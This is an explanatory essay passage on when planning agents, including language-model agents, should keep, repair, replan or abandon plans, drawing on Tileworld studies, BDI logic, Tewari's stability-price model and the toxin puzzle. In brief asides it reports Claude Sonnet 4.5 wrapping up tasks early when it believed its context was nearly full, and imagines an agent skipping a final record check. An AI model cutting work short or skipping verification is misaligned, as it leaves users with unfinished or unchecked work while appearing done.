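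Which setting does better depends on how far the agent must walk, which the rule ignores. The more refined of Pollack and Ringuette's two methods of deliberation divides a hole's points by the distance from the agent to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed. Suppose each hole needs one tile, and the 5-point hole is 10 steps away with its tile one step from it. Its value is 5 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 0.42. If the 8-point hole is 20 steps away and 3 steps from a tile, its value is 8 ÷ (20 + 6), or about 0.31, so the agent with *v* at 2 has spent time only to confirm its original choice. If the 8-point hole is 2 steps away and one step from a tile, its value is 8 ÷ (2 + 2), or 2, so the agent with *v* at 4 has passed up a much better hole.

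The threshold can also be negative. With *v* at −3, the agent would reconsider for any hole worth more than 2 points, and with *v* at minus infinity it would reconsider for every hole.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tried a simpler policy in 1991, using a stripped-down Tileworld and no override. Their bold agent never reconsidered until it had finished with its current hole. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reconsidering, but the cautious agent did best when the world changed very quickly. Cariani calls agents like the first one stubborn, because he thinks sticking to a plan whatever happens isn't really bold.

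Pollack later ran a larger experiment with the original kind of filter in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The agent had more to deliberate about in the new Tileworld because it had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. More committed agents generally scored higher, although beyond a certain point further commitment made no difference.

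The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again. It never became negative, but it was not statistically significant at either end of the range. Pollack explains the curve by two effects that both grow with the rate of change. In a faster world there are more options to think about and less time to respond, so reducing deliberation helps more. But more tasks also go undone, so each missed opportunity matters more.

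These results seem to conflict with Kinny and Georgeff's finding that cautious agents do better when the world changes very fast. An experiment in Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* suggests that planning time explains at least part of the difference. When planning took no time, their bold agent beat the cautious one only up to a certain rate of change (about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80), above which the cautious one did better. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it replanned after every move. So a designer has to know both how fast the world changes and how much the agent loses by stopping to plan.

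Schut and Wooldridge's main interest was an agent that chooses its own level of commitment while it runs. They borrow from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald the idea of treating deliberation as one more action, with an estimated value and a cost in time. The agent deliberates when this looks better than taking the next step of its plan. In Tileworld that becomes a comparison of two rough estimates. The agent keeps going if

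distance to the intended hole < average distance to any square ÷ estimated number of new holes

and deliberates otherwise. The number of new holes is an estimate of how many have appeared since the agent last deliberated. If the intended hole is 4 steps away, the average distance is 12 and about 2 holes have appeared, the agent compares 4 with 6 and carries on. Once about 4 holes have appeared, it compares 4 with 3 and thinks again.

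When planning took no time, this adaptive agent outperformed both fixed policies at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its score came close to the bold agent's, but it needed far fewer moves. It also became less committed, which is surprising if commitment is a way to save on planning. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens while the agent is planning, so the plan is out of date sooner. The agent had the considerable advantage of knowing in advance how often holes appear, and that rate stayed the same throughout each run.

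### Cariani's objections and proposal

Cariani thinks that none of these rules works as a general account of reconsideration. Pollack and Ringuette's rule compares points. If the agent's aim were to reach a fixed total as soon as possible, a small hole right next to it might be exactly what it needed, but the rule would never make the agent consider it. Rules based on time are flawed because an agent should reconsider when its circumstances or wants change, and the mere passing of ten ticks is neither kind of change.

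One repair is to replace points with overall desirability and reopen the plan when some alternative is sufficiently more desirable than the current goal. But the agent would then do most of its deliberating just to decide whether to reopen the plan, because deliberation is itself a comparison of how desirable the options are. Desirability also has no natural unit, though this is a smaller problem because a designer can set the threshold for a particular scale.

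Cariani argues against Schut and Wooldridge that distance and the number of new holes are only two of many features that bear on whether to deliberate. Their rule ignores how many points holes are worth and whether new ones are nearby. It also makes the agent more likely to keep its plan near the edge of the grid, because the average distance is greater there. He also doubts that the rule should be called reasoning about reasoning, since the agent only runs a simple test on its surroundings. This last objection is mostly about a label, and the rule performed well in the simulations. But the objection supports his broader point that a rule for reopening plans need not resemble deliberation, and may work better as something like a reflex.

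Cariani's own proposal starts from the things that make an option desirable, which he calls determinants. In Tileworld these include points and distances. Some of them the agent knows already or can estimate reliably at almost no cost, and the override should look only at those. An agent reopens its plan when, for at least one such feature *d*,

*d*(alternative) − *d*(current intention) > the threshold for *d*

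Each feature has its own threshold. For example, an agent might reconsider when a new hole is worth more than 4 extra points or saves more than 5 steps. It is heading for the 5-point hole 10 steps away when the 8-point hole appears 2 steps away. The gain of 3 points is not enough, but the saving of 8 steps is, so the agent reconsiders. Under the points rule with *v* at 4, the agent ignored this hole. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only feature.

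Two restrictions limit how much computation the check takes. First, the agent ignores features it would have to investigate. If it could see a hole's points only from close by, a distant hole's points could not trigger reconsideration. Second, it compares an alternative only with its present answer to the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If the plan has no answer to that question, the agent sets the option aside until ordinary planning reaches it.

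The proposal is more general than its rivals, but Cariani has not run it in a simulation and acknowledges an urgent need for such comparisons. Because the agent looks at features one at a time, an option that is excellent in one respect and hopeless in every other will trigger reconsideration, and this will happen more often the more features the agent tracks. Unless the thresholds are high enough, an agent that tracks many features could behave much like Kinny and Georgeff's cautious one. As with *v*, the choice of thresholds determines how stable the plan is, and Cariani does not settle how to choose them.

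### Conditions for dropping a goal

The override rules all apply only when an alternative comes along. Other researchers study when an agent may give up a goal, whether or not it has something better to do. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. In their formalism, an agent with a fanatical commitment keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable. An agent with a relativised commitment may also drop the goal when a further specified condition holds. That condition can concern another agent's intentions, and Cohen and Levesque use this to give a preliminary account of commitments between people.

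Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, offer a finer classification. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and the name covers systems built on the same three attitudes as the 1988 design. They picture the future as a branching tree, where each branch is a course that events could take. A statement is *inevitable* if it is true on every branch and *optional* if it is true on at least one. Their forms of commitment share a pattern:

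INTEND(inevitable ◊φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◊φ) U X)

The symbol ◊ means "eventually" and U means "until". If an agent intends that φ will come about, whichever branch events take, then it will go on intending this until X. The kinds of commitment differ in X:

- **Blind:** the agent believes φ.
- **Single-minded:** the agent believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is possible.
- **Open-minded:** the agent believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal.

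A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. Another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms rules out endless delay, so the agent must eventually give up every intention, which means it must at some point believe that each has succeeded. Their axioms also let an agent intend only what it believes possible, so a blindly committed agent can never conclude that its intention is hopeless, however strong the evidence. Rao and Georgeff find the success theorem of limited use, since it holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intention.

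Agents can also combine these attitudes. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It can change its aims, but once it commits to a means, it does not reconsider that means while it remains possible.

### The failed step four

When the shop's agent discovers in session three that step four is impossible, none of the override rules applies directly, because no better alternative has turned up. Bratman and colleagues deal with such cases separately. An agent gives up any part of its plan that it comes to believe it cannot carry out. If that part was a means to an end the agent still intends, the plan now has a gap, which the means-end reasoner tries to fill. They leave open how an agent with limited resources should monitor its beliefs for such changes.

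Under single-minded commitment, the agent rightly drops step four once it believes the step is impossible, while a blindly committed agent would keep it until it believed, wrongly, that the old database was sending its changes. But the agent needs good evidence that the step is impossible, and a single refused connection might be a temporary fault. Rao and Georgeff distinguish a failed attempt from the loss of the option, and an agent should do the same. The host's written rules are much better evidence than one error message.

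After dropping the step, the agent needs a replacement. Writing to both databases passes the compatibility filter, and so does running a copying job. Switching all the programs at once conflicts with the logged decision, so the agent considers it only if the override lets it through.

Cariani's rule might allow the agent to reconsider switching the programs one at a time. Suppose the list from step one shows that eight programs use the database. While step four looked feasible, switching them one at a time required no extra code to keep the databases in sync. Without step four, the agent may have to change how all eight programs save their records, which switching everything at once would avoid. The agent can see this difference from its own list. If its threshold for work saved is five programs, it should reopen the decision about how to switch, but if the threshold is ten, it should not.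 The original reasons for the decision still hold, but the failure of step four means that carrying it out takes more work.

Reopening the decision would not commit the agent to changing it. The agent would have to weigh the work saved against a fault that could stop every program and a couple of hours with the shop closed. It should ask the shopkeeper about the closure. If it keeps the original decision, it only has to revise step four. If it changes the decision, it can delete step four but must rewrite step five and correct the log.

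The goal of moving the records still stands after all this, because the move is still possible and the shopkeeper still wants it. Single-minded and open-minded agents would behave differently only if the shopkeeper called off the move. A single-minded agent would then carry on because it could still move the records, while an open-minded agent would stop if it had the goal only because the shopkeeper did.

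Rao and Georgeff's mixed agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. In the shop, it would replace step four when that became impossible and would stop if the shopkeeper cancelled the move. But if it followed this strategy strictly, it would not accept the shopkeeper's edit to step five, which changes only a means. Switching the programs one at a time is still possible, so the agent would go on intending to do it. To accept the edit, it would have to hold its means, as well as its aim, with something like Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitment, keeping each step only as long as it believes that the shopkeeper still wants the work done that way.

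## What happens to commitment when replanning is cheap

The rules for reopening a plan all assume that thinking again takes time or effort, and so does Bratman's first reason for having stable intentions, that they save deliberation. But a language model can write a new six-step plan for the shop in seconds. Pollack and Ringuette saw this problem when they built Tileworld. Cariani notes that they allowed that a separate filter "may be redundant" where deliberation is extremely simple. An agent that can plan with almost no effort might as well plan again whenever anything changes, and then its written plan settles very little about what it will do.

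Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models this choice mathematically and concludes that an agent able to replan at no cost should stick to its old plan only for the sake of those who rely on it. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments the author may hold.

### Repair, replan or abandon

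In Tewari's model, when an agent's plan breaks partway through, the agent can repair the damaged part, replan from the current state, or abandon the goal, for instance by handing the problem to a person.

Changing a plan also burdens others, since someone may have approved the old plan, and other people or programs may have arranged their work around it. Tewari represents this burden with the stability price, σ, a penalty on the agent for each unit of distance between the old plan and the new one. The distance is the number of steps that appear in only one of the two plans, so it was 2 when the shop's agent replaced step four, one for the old step and one for the new.

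The table lists the other quantities with Tewari's baseline values. Three of them grow with the depth of the damage, *d*, and the last column gives their values at *d* = 0.5.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | At *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | steps still to be done | 30 | 30 |
| *d* | share of those steps that the damage reaches | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| *V* | value of carrying out the best plan now available | 40 | 40 |
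| *W* | value of abandoning the goal | 30 | 30 |
| cₚ | cost of making a new plan | 3 | 3 |
| cᵣ | cost of working out a repair | 6*d*^1.2 | 2.61 |
| Δ | how far the repaired plan falls short of the best one | 8*d*^1.5 | 2.83 |
| δₚ | distance per remaining step when replanning | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| δᵣ | distance per remaining step when repairing | 0.25*d* | 0.125 |

The agent chooses the response with the highest payoff:

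- Repair: *V* − Δ − cᵣ − σ*n*δᵣ
- Replan: *V* − cₚ − σ*n*δₚ
- Abandon: *W*

In this model, replanning always finds the best available plan, so only repair loses quality. Tewari deliberately makes this assumption, which favours replanning, and repair is still the better choice in many cases.

### How damage spreads through a plan

The depth *d* depends on how the steps hang together as well as on how many of them break. When a step fails, Tewari counts that step and every later step that depends on it, directly or through other steps. If one step breaks at random, the expected number of affected steps is

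1 + *R* ÷ *n*

where *R* is the number of pairs of steps in which the second depends on the first. After session two, the shop's plan has three steps left. Step five depends on step four, and step six depends on both, so *R* is 3 and a random break affects 1 + 3 ÷ 3 = 2 steps on average.

If all the steps in a plan are independent, a break in one affects only that step. If each step depends on the one before, a break affects (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 steps on average, which is 15.5 for a plan of 30. Splitting those 30 steps into three separate chains of ten lowers the average to 5.5. A plan whose parts can proceed separately is therefore less fragile, and a designer can calculate the average before work begins.

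The measure *d* is a worst case, and Tewari acknowledges that it overstates the damage when a lost step has a substitute. When step four of the shop's plan broke, every remaining step counted as damaged, so *d* was 1. But steps five and six did not have to change, because having each program write to both databases served the same purpose as step four.

### The threshold and the stability price

As *d* grows, repair takes more work and gives a worse result, while the work of replanning stays the same. The better choice therefore switches from repair to replanning at no more than one depth. With the baseline figures and a stability price of zero, that depth is about 0.32. One random break in a fully serial plan has an average depth of 15.5 ÷ 30, or about 0.52, where replanning is better. In the plan with three chains, the average depth is about 0.18, where repair is better.

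A higher stability penalty σ makes repair the better choice at greater depths of damage. At σ = 0.25, repair beats replanning up to a depth of about 0.65, and from σ of about 0.67 upwards it does so at any depth. Once σ passes about 0.29, however, a new plan is worth less than the 30 the agent gets by giving up, so an agent with a badly damaged plan should hand the job back.

To see how the price works, suppose that *d* is 0.5, as when step 16 of a serial 30-step plan turns out to be impossible before any step has begun. Repair is worth 40 − 2.83 − 2.61 − 3.75σ, or 34.56 − 3.75σ. Replanning is worth 40 − 3 − 24σ, or 37 − 24σ. If nobody relies on the plan, σ is zero and replanning wins by 2.44. Each unit of σ takes 20.25 more from replanning than from repair, so the two are equal when σ is 2.44 ÷ 20.25, or about 0.12. Tewari's general formula for this break-even price is

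σ* = (Δ + cᵣ − cₚ) ÷ (*n* × (δₚ − δᵣ))

Above that threshold of 0.12, the agent should keep the repaired plan even though a new one would be better in itself. The threshold isn't very high. At 0.12, the people who rely on the plan lose about 2.9 in total from a complete rewrite, around 7% of the value of the whole job.

If replanning becomes free, cₚ is zero and the break-even price rises to 5.44 ÷ 20.25, or about 0.27. Others must rely on the plan more than twice as heavily as before to justify keeping it. This calculation makes only replanning free, which is odd if the same language model also does the repairs. If repair is free as well, only the loss of quality counts against keeping the plan, and the break-even price is about 0.14.

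### When replanning is free

When σ is zero, the depth at which the agent should replan approaches zero as the resources needed to replan approach zero. An agent that optimizes only the quality of its plan should then replan at almost every disturbance, which Tewari calls churn. Each new plan is the best choice by the agent's own measure, but that measure omits the harm to everybody who had relied on the previous plan. Tewari therefore recommends that designers measure how much each revision changes the plan and penalize the agent for the change.

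Small damage is an exception. If a repair takes no effort and leaves the plan as good as a new one, the agent has no reason to replan. In the shop, an agent that finds a misspelled table name in step two can correct the name and keep the plan.

The stability price discourages revising a plan but not reconsidering it, so it does not make the plan stable in Bratman's sense. Tewari's agent reconsiders its plan after every disruption and compares all three responses, whereas Bratman's filter would normally exclude options that conflict with the plan. The agent treats the stability price as an ordinary reason and weighs it with the others. This seems a natural form of commitment for an agent that can replan easily but whose changes burden other people. It also avoids the bootstrapping problem, because a decision gains no weight merely from being written in the file. If nobody has read it or built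 on it, its stability price is zero.

Bratman's second rationale, coordination, therefore holds up better than his first when planning takes little effort. But an agent's own later sessions also rely on its plan, and Tewari's model accounts for this only in part. A new plan starts from the current state, so it can take into account tables the agent has already created if the session writing it has information about them.

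### Putting up with a plan one would not choose afresh

In the cases so far, the plan no longer worked and the agent had to respond. Tewari also models a plan that still works but fits its circumstances less and less well. In each period the agent can either keep the plan and accept the losses from the poor fit, or use resources to revise it.

In the simplest version there are two periods. Let θ be the cost per period of the poor fit, κ the cost of revising, and *p* the chance that a new disruption arrives before the second period. If one does, the agent faces the same situation whether or not it has already revised, so that possibility cancels out. Otherwise, carrying on means paying θ twice. The expected cost of carrying on is (2 − *p*)θ, so the agent should keep its plan as long as

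θ ≤ κ ÷ (2 − *p*)

Suppose an awkward batch size adds 10 minutes to each of the shop's agent's sessions, and revising the plan takes 15 minutes. If nothing else is going to change, revising is worthwhile when the delay exceeds 7.5 minutes per session, so the agent should revise. If there is an 80% chance that something else will disrupt the plan before the next session, the limit rises to 12.5 minutes, so the agent should keep the plan. An agent with no plan would not choose the awkward batch size, but an agent that already has it may be right to keep it. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis, borrowing a term that economists use for investments that are costly to reverse.

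This result holds whenever each revision takes some fixed effort, even if only the agent's own. It doesn't require anyone else to rely on the plan, unlike the choice between repair and replanning. In practice the effort of revision may be mostly human. If the shopkeeper has to approve each new version, a one-word change and a complete rewrite both need another approval. The approval doesn't affect whether repair or replanning is better, but it is a reason to tolerate minor faults and correct several at once.

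The longer version of the model adds what Tewari calls patch debt, a recurring penalty that grows with each repair since the last fresh plan. Eventually the penalty outweighs what the agent saves by repairing again, and the agent should rebuild the plan. The agent may never reach that point if each repair also tidies the plan. OpenAI's template, which requires the agent to carry every revision through all sections of the plan, is an attempt at such repairs.

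### Evidence from planning programs

Tewari checked the mathematics with a separate program, which recalculated the payoffs about 1.6 million times and found no case that contradicted the stated results. This is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but it does not show that agents face the payoffs the model assumes. Tewari did not run any agents or fit any values to data, and relies on two earlier experiments to justify the assumptions.

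*Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared planning from scratch with a program that adapts an existing plan. Adapting kept more of the plan and could also be quicker. In one set of delivery problems, according to Tewari, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step and replanning changed 66.0%. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) confirmed the advantage of repair on more than 700 problems. It also tested disruptions in the middle of a plan, whereas the 2006 program could repair a plan only before execution began. These programs searched for plans step by step, so their speeds are weak evidence about language models, and the difference in how much of the plan survives is more relevant.

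The newer experiment did involve language models. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, gave travel-planning systems an accepted itinerary and then made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. They compared three methods:

- **Full replanning:** a language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a conventional solver finds a new itinerary.
- **Hierarchical repair:** a conventional program reworks the part of the itinerary that failed, and widens the repair if that is not enough. It uses no language model.
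- **Direct editing:** a language model adds, replaces or deletes items.

The table gives results for the repair program and for the versions that used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The number of edits and the share of the itinerary kept are averages over successful repairs.

| Method | Disruptions | Success | Edits | Itinerary kept | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | one | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 1,369 |
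| Hierarchical repair | one | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 0 |
| Direct editing | one | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 23,469 |
| Full replanning | several at once | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% | 1,594 |
| Hierarchical repair | several at once | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% | 0 |
| Direct editing | several at once | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% | 67,631 |

After a single disruption, full replanning and hierarchical repair succeeded almost equally often, so they differed mainly in how much of the plan they changed. After several disruptions at once, replanning did better than repair with Gemini but worse with the other two language models tested. Tewari interprets this as the predicted switch from repair to replanning as damage increases. The results fit that interpretation, but Yuan and colleagues caution that the single and multiple cases used different itineraries, so the number of disruptions may not explain the difference.

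The token counts are harder to fit into Tewari's model, which assumes that repair takes almost no effort when the damage is slight and more as the damage grows. Direct editing used 17 times as many tokens as full replanning to make a single change, because the language model had to work with the whole itinerary and its alternatives. In replanning, it made one short call and left the search to the solver. If repair takes more effort than replanning even for slight damage, an agent with no stability price has even less reason to keep its plan than the baseline suggests.

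Abandonment also depends on the agent being able to tell that its other options have failed, because otherwise it can't compare them with giving up. The model assumes this ability. In 125 of the 500 single-disruption cases, no itinerary could meet the traveller's requirements, and the right response was to report this. Most versions did so nearly every time, but the version that used direct editing with one language model recognised only 48% of these cases.

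Replanning doesn't have to mean large changes, though. The replanner in this experiment had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) treats replanning as solving a new problem under constraints from the old plan, and starting afresh is the case with no constraints. An agent that can write a plan in seconds can easily discard the old one. It could also write twenty new plans and choose the good one that changes least, so that few people are disturbed.

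### Who relies on which step

Neither Fox and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues measured the burden that plan changes place on people. Yuan and colleagues counted edits to the itinerary, but no traveller had to rearrange a holiday. Tewari leaves the designer to set the penalty for changing the plan, so the claim that reliance sustains commitment depends on how accurately the designer estimates people's reliance on the plan.

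There are good reasons to think that changing a plan has drawbacks. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that an agent may have to communicate changes to others who planned around the old version, and explain them to a supervisor. Earlier, in a paper in the 2005 *Poster Session* of ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued that the usual reasons for preserving a plan all depend on the presence of other agents. Tewari's result about free replanning expresses this idea mathematically.

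Cushing and Kambhampati call minimal change, which keeps the new plan as close as possible to the old one, a "crude heuristic" for respecting commitments. In their example, Romeo plans to travel to Los Angeles for a conference and arranges to meet his friend Bob there. Then the hotel burns down and the organisers cancel the conference. A rule that rewards keeping the old plan would still send Romeo to Los Angeles, which makes sense if Bob is expecting him but would be pointless if they had never arranged to meet. Cushing and Kambhampati propose adding each commitment to the new planning problem as a goal with its own value, which the planner can give up if keeping it isn't worth it.

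Talamadupula and colleagues found that similarity to the old plan could not replace commitments in a simulated warehouse, because a planner that optimised one did worse on the other.

A uniform penalty σ for each changed step is seriously flawed because it ignores who relies on the step. Suppose the shopkeeper has told customers that the shop will close for two hours on Sunday night. Moving the closure to Monday changes one line of the plan and inconveniences many people, while rewriting how the agent copies records might change ten lines and affect nobody. Yet σ penalizes the second change more. A written plan allows the penalty to depend on reliance instead, because the file can record beside each step who relies on it and for what. This also helps with measurement. The distance between two plans in ordinary English depends on whether a reworded step counts as the same step, but a promise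 to keep the shop open until Sunday stays the same when somebody rewords the step.

The people concerned can also sometimes release the agent from a plan that others rely on. When the shopkeeper changes the plan, this sets back a colleague who had prepared for the old version, and the agent should mention it. But the shopkeeper has the authority to make the change anyway, and the disruption does not give the agent a veto.

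### Costs that remain

Writing the new plan is only part of the work of replanning. The solver in the travel experiment was given the available flights and hotels. A coding agent that replans the shop's move has to find out which records it has copied and which programs use each table, and may have to reread thousands of lines of code to do it. Talamadupula and colleagues give another reason to keep a plan that involves nobody else. An agent with an incomplete picture of the world may have to test the new plan, through simulation or extra computation, when it has already tested the old one. The model could include all this work in cₚ, but then cₚ is not close to zero merely because the text of a plan takes little compute to generate.

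Checking the extent of the damage also uses resources, and Tewari shows that it is worthwhile only when the result could change what the agent does. With the baseline figures and σ at 0.25, suppose the damage is equally likely to affect 20% or 90% of the remaining steps. Repair is best in the first case and replanning in the second, so knowing which case applies is worth up to about 2.4, almost as much as the baseline cost of a new plan. If the agent already knows that the damage is very deep, it should replan without checking.

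Replanning can also lose information. Cushing and Kambhampati imagine that Romeo's car will not start. A planning program that knows only where Romeo is and where he wants to go would propose driving again, because neither has changed. The shop's agent could make the same mistake in session four if it deleted the file and planned afresh with an empty context window. The two databases would not show that the host forbids sending changes from the old one, so the new plan might well include the old step four. The agent can safely replace the steps whenever a better set is available, but it needs to keep the record of what it has tried and why any attempts failed.

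## Keeping to a plan after one's judgement has shifted

The rules for reopening a plan cover only when to reconsider it. After reconsidering, a planner may prefer to do something else, even though the plan still works and nobody else relies on it. Philosophers disagree about whether it can then be rational to carry on, most sharply over a short puzzle from 1983.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you then change your mind.

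| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You had the intention at midnight | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| You did not have it | a day's illness | nothing |

In both rows you do better by not drinking, and by the afternoon nothing you do can move you from one row to the other. You can foresee this at midnight. But if you plan to take the money and then change your mind, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect no intention. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis, or signing away your assets to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink. So although you would happily suffer a day's illness for a million dollars, you seem unable to make the trade.

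Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. In his puzzle, a million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink a toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. You therefore cannot intend to drink it at will, just as you cannot believe something at will without evidence. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention simply by deciding to, and names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the main dissenters.

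Writing down a plan would not help an agent form the intention to drink the toxin, because it could type "drink the toxin tomorrow" into its file at midnight while expecting to delete the line in the morning.

### Resolute and sophisticated choosers

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016) explains that McClennen's resolute chooser commits to the plan that seems best at the start and sticks to it whether or not it still seems best. A resolute chooser can therefore intend to drink the toxin, drink it, and end up with both the money and a brief illness.

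Gauthier defends a similar view with a limit, according to Duncan MacIntosh's summary of his 1994 article *Assure and Threaten*. Gauthier holds that rational choice aims to make one's life go as well as possible, and that the right way to deliberate is whichever way best achieves this. People who only compare the actions currently open to them never get the million. But he also holds that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. Drinking the toxin stays within this limit, because without the intention you would have had nothing.

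A failed threat does not pass Gauthier's test. Suppose a supplier threatens to stop trading with a large customer unless the customer pays more, and the customer refuses. If the supplier would lose more by cutting off the customer than it would have lost by never making the threat, the test rules out carrying out the threat. A supplier who could foresee this could not rationally have intended to carry it out either.

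A sophisticated chooser accepts that what is rational at any moment depends on one's preferences at that moment. They form only intentions they expect to carry out, and plan around their predictable lapses. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a diner who values one glass of wine and a productive evening above two glasses and no work, but who briefly prefers the second glass whenever it is on offer. Suppose the diner normally values one glass and an evening's work at 10, no wine and an evening's work at 7, and two glasses with no work at 5. When the waiter comes round, the diner values two glasses at 12 for a few minutes.

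The sophisticated diner knows that a first glass will lead to a second, so compares water (7) with two glasses (5) and orders water. The resolute diner has one glass, refuses a second and gets 10.

Resolute choice leads to a better outcome here and in the toxin puzzle, where the sophisticated chooser gets nothing. But it is hard to explain why resolute choice is rational at the moment of action. By the afternoon the drinker has already secured the million, and drinking the toxin would only make them ill. One objection, made in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that strong resolution leaves too little room for agency at the time of action and makes a person resemble a machine locked into a plan. The comparison is less damaging when the planner is a computer program, but a designer who wants an agent to notice when step four has become impossible also doesn't want it to ignore its current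 judgement.

### Bratman's no-regret condition

Bratman wants to say that the diner should refuse the second glass and that nobody should drink the toxin. He adds a condition about how things will look when the plan is over. Sticking to a plan against your present preference can be rational if

1. you would be glad at the plan's end that you had stuck to it, and
2. you would regret it at the plan's end if you had not.

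The diner meets both parts. After dinner they would be pleased to be working, and sorry if they were too sleepy to work. The toxin case fails both, since someone who drank the toxin would be ill for no gain, and someone who didn't would have the money and no regrets. Both people's preferences shift after they make the plan, but only the diner's shift is temporary.

Bratman thinks that because stable plans are useful, there is a presumption in favour of following them even after you have reopened the question, provided you don't distrust the way you formed them. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the alternative but adds no weight to the plan. A clear preference for something else normally meets that burden, and following the plan anyway would be what Bratman calls "policy worship", a relative of the rule-worship that Smart objected to. Foreseeing that you will regret abandoning the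 plan changes this. Planners identify with their own future point of view, so a preference they know they will disown has less authority over them now.

His second argument for the diner is that the policy of having one glass organises many evenings, while the wish for another "just this once" concerns only the next few minutes, so the policy has a better claim to represent where the person stands. In *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), Bratman returned to the appeal to regret and defended it for cases where the person has learned nothing relevant since making the plan. Edward Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that a person's view from the end of the plan matters, but he thinks the regret concerns trust. On his account, an intention is stable because you trust the earlier self who formed it and want to avoid regretting that trust.

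A weakness of the condition is that giving way can change the person who later looks back. Someone who abandons a degree to join a band may come to love the life and never regret the choice. The second part of the condition then fails, however good the reasons for finishing the degree were. It is also doubtful that regret can be attributed to an AI agent.

But the condition does not strictly require a feeling. An agent could predict whether a later session, with the results in front of it, would endorse a departure from the plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the kind of shift involved when it tended to wrap up early because it thought its context window was nearly full. Suppose the shop's agent, late in a long session, decides that it can skip comparing the last batch of copied records with the originals. A fresh session would not be inclined to skip the check, and might well find records missing.

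### Holton's resolutions

Bratman and McClennen both try to justify a person who keeps to a plan after reconsidering the options and being tempted. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, thinks it is better not to reconsider. He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary inclinations that the person fears having later. Most intentions are not resolutions, and *The Normative Power of Resolutions* points out that it would be silly to call a plan to make pizza rather than pasta for dinner a resolution. The steps of the shop's plan are mostly ordinary intentions. A line such as "Compare every record before calling the move finished, even if the copy looks complete" comes closer to a resolution, because it was written with a particular lapse in mind.

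Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution under pressure from the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. On this view, someone who thinks he ought to give up meat but has never intended to is inconsistent but not weak-willed. Keeping a resolution isn't always a virtue. If you resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it is like, and after one day your thirst is far worse than you imagined, carrying on is mere stubbornness.

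The reason to avoid reconsidering is that temptation tends to change people's judgement as well as their desires. Holton's explanation, as Liberman reports it, is that people foresee that they are likely to give in, dislike thinking that they will do something they believe to be a mistake, and ease the discomfort by deciding that it isn't a mistake after all. A smoker who reopens the question with a cigarette in reach is relying on judgement that the cigarette has already affected, whereas a smoker who doesn't reconsider gives that judgement no opportunity to shift. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton accordingly analyses a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let that intention be deflected.

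This differs from clinging to a belief against the evidence. Holton accepts that usefulness is a bad guide to what to believe, since a false belief can be more useful than a true one, but he suggests that it may be a good guide to what to do. People with willpower do better at reaching their long-term goals. The smoker also needn't hold any belief against the evidence, having never assessed the case for this particular cigarette. The smoker's view of what would be best could change, but it hasn't yet. A smoker who had weighed the case, found it convincing and refused to admit this would be in a worse position.

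Holton uses the same point to answer a version of the bootstrapping objection. Suppose a young, healthy smoker wants to give up soon. If she has resolved to stop next week, she has no reason to forgo today's cigarette, but if she has resolved to stop today, she seems to have one. The resolution alone therefore appears to have created a reason. Holton replies by distinguishing reconsidering a resolution from revising it. If the smoker did reconsider, the resolution would add nothing to the case against smoking, and she might reasonably light up. But it is reasonable for her not to reconsider, because of the benefits of being able to hold to resolutions. Like Bratman's habits of reconsideration, this reply doesn't help anyone who has already thought the matter through, and agents that reason at length in text before each action will often be in that position.

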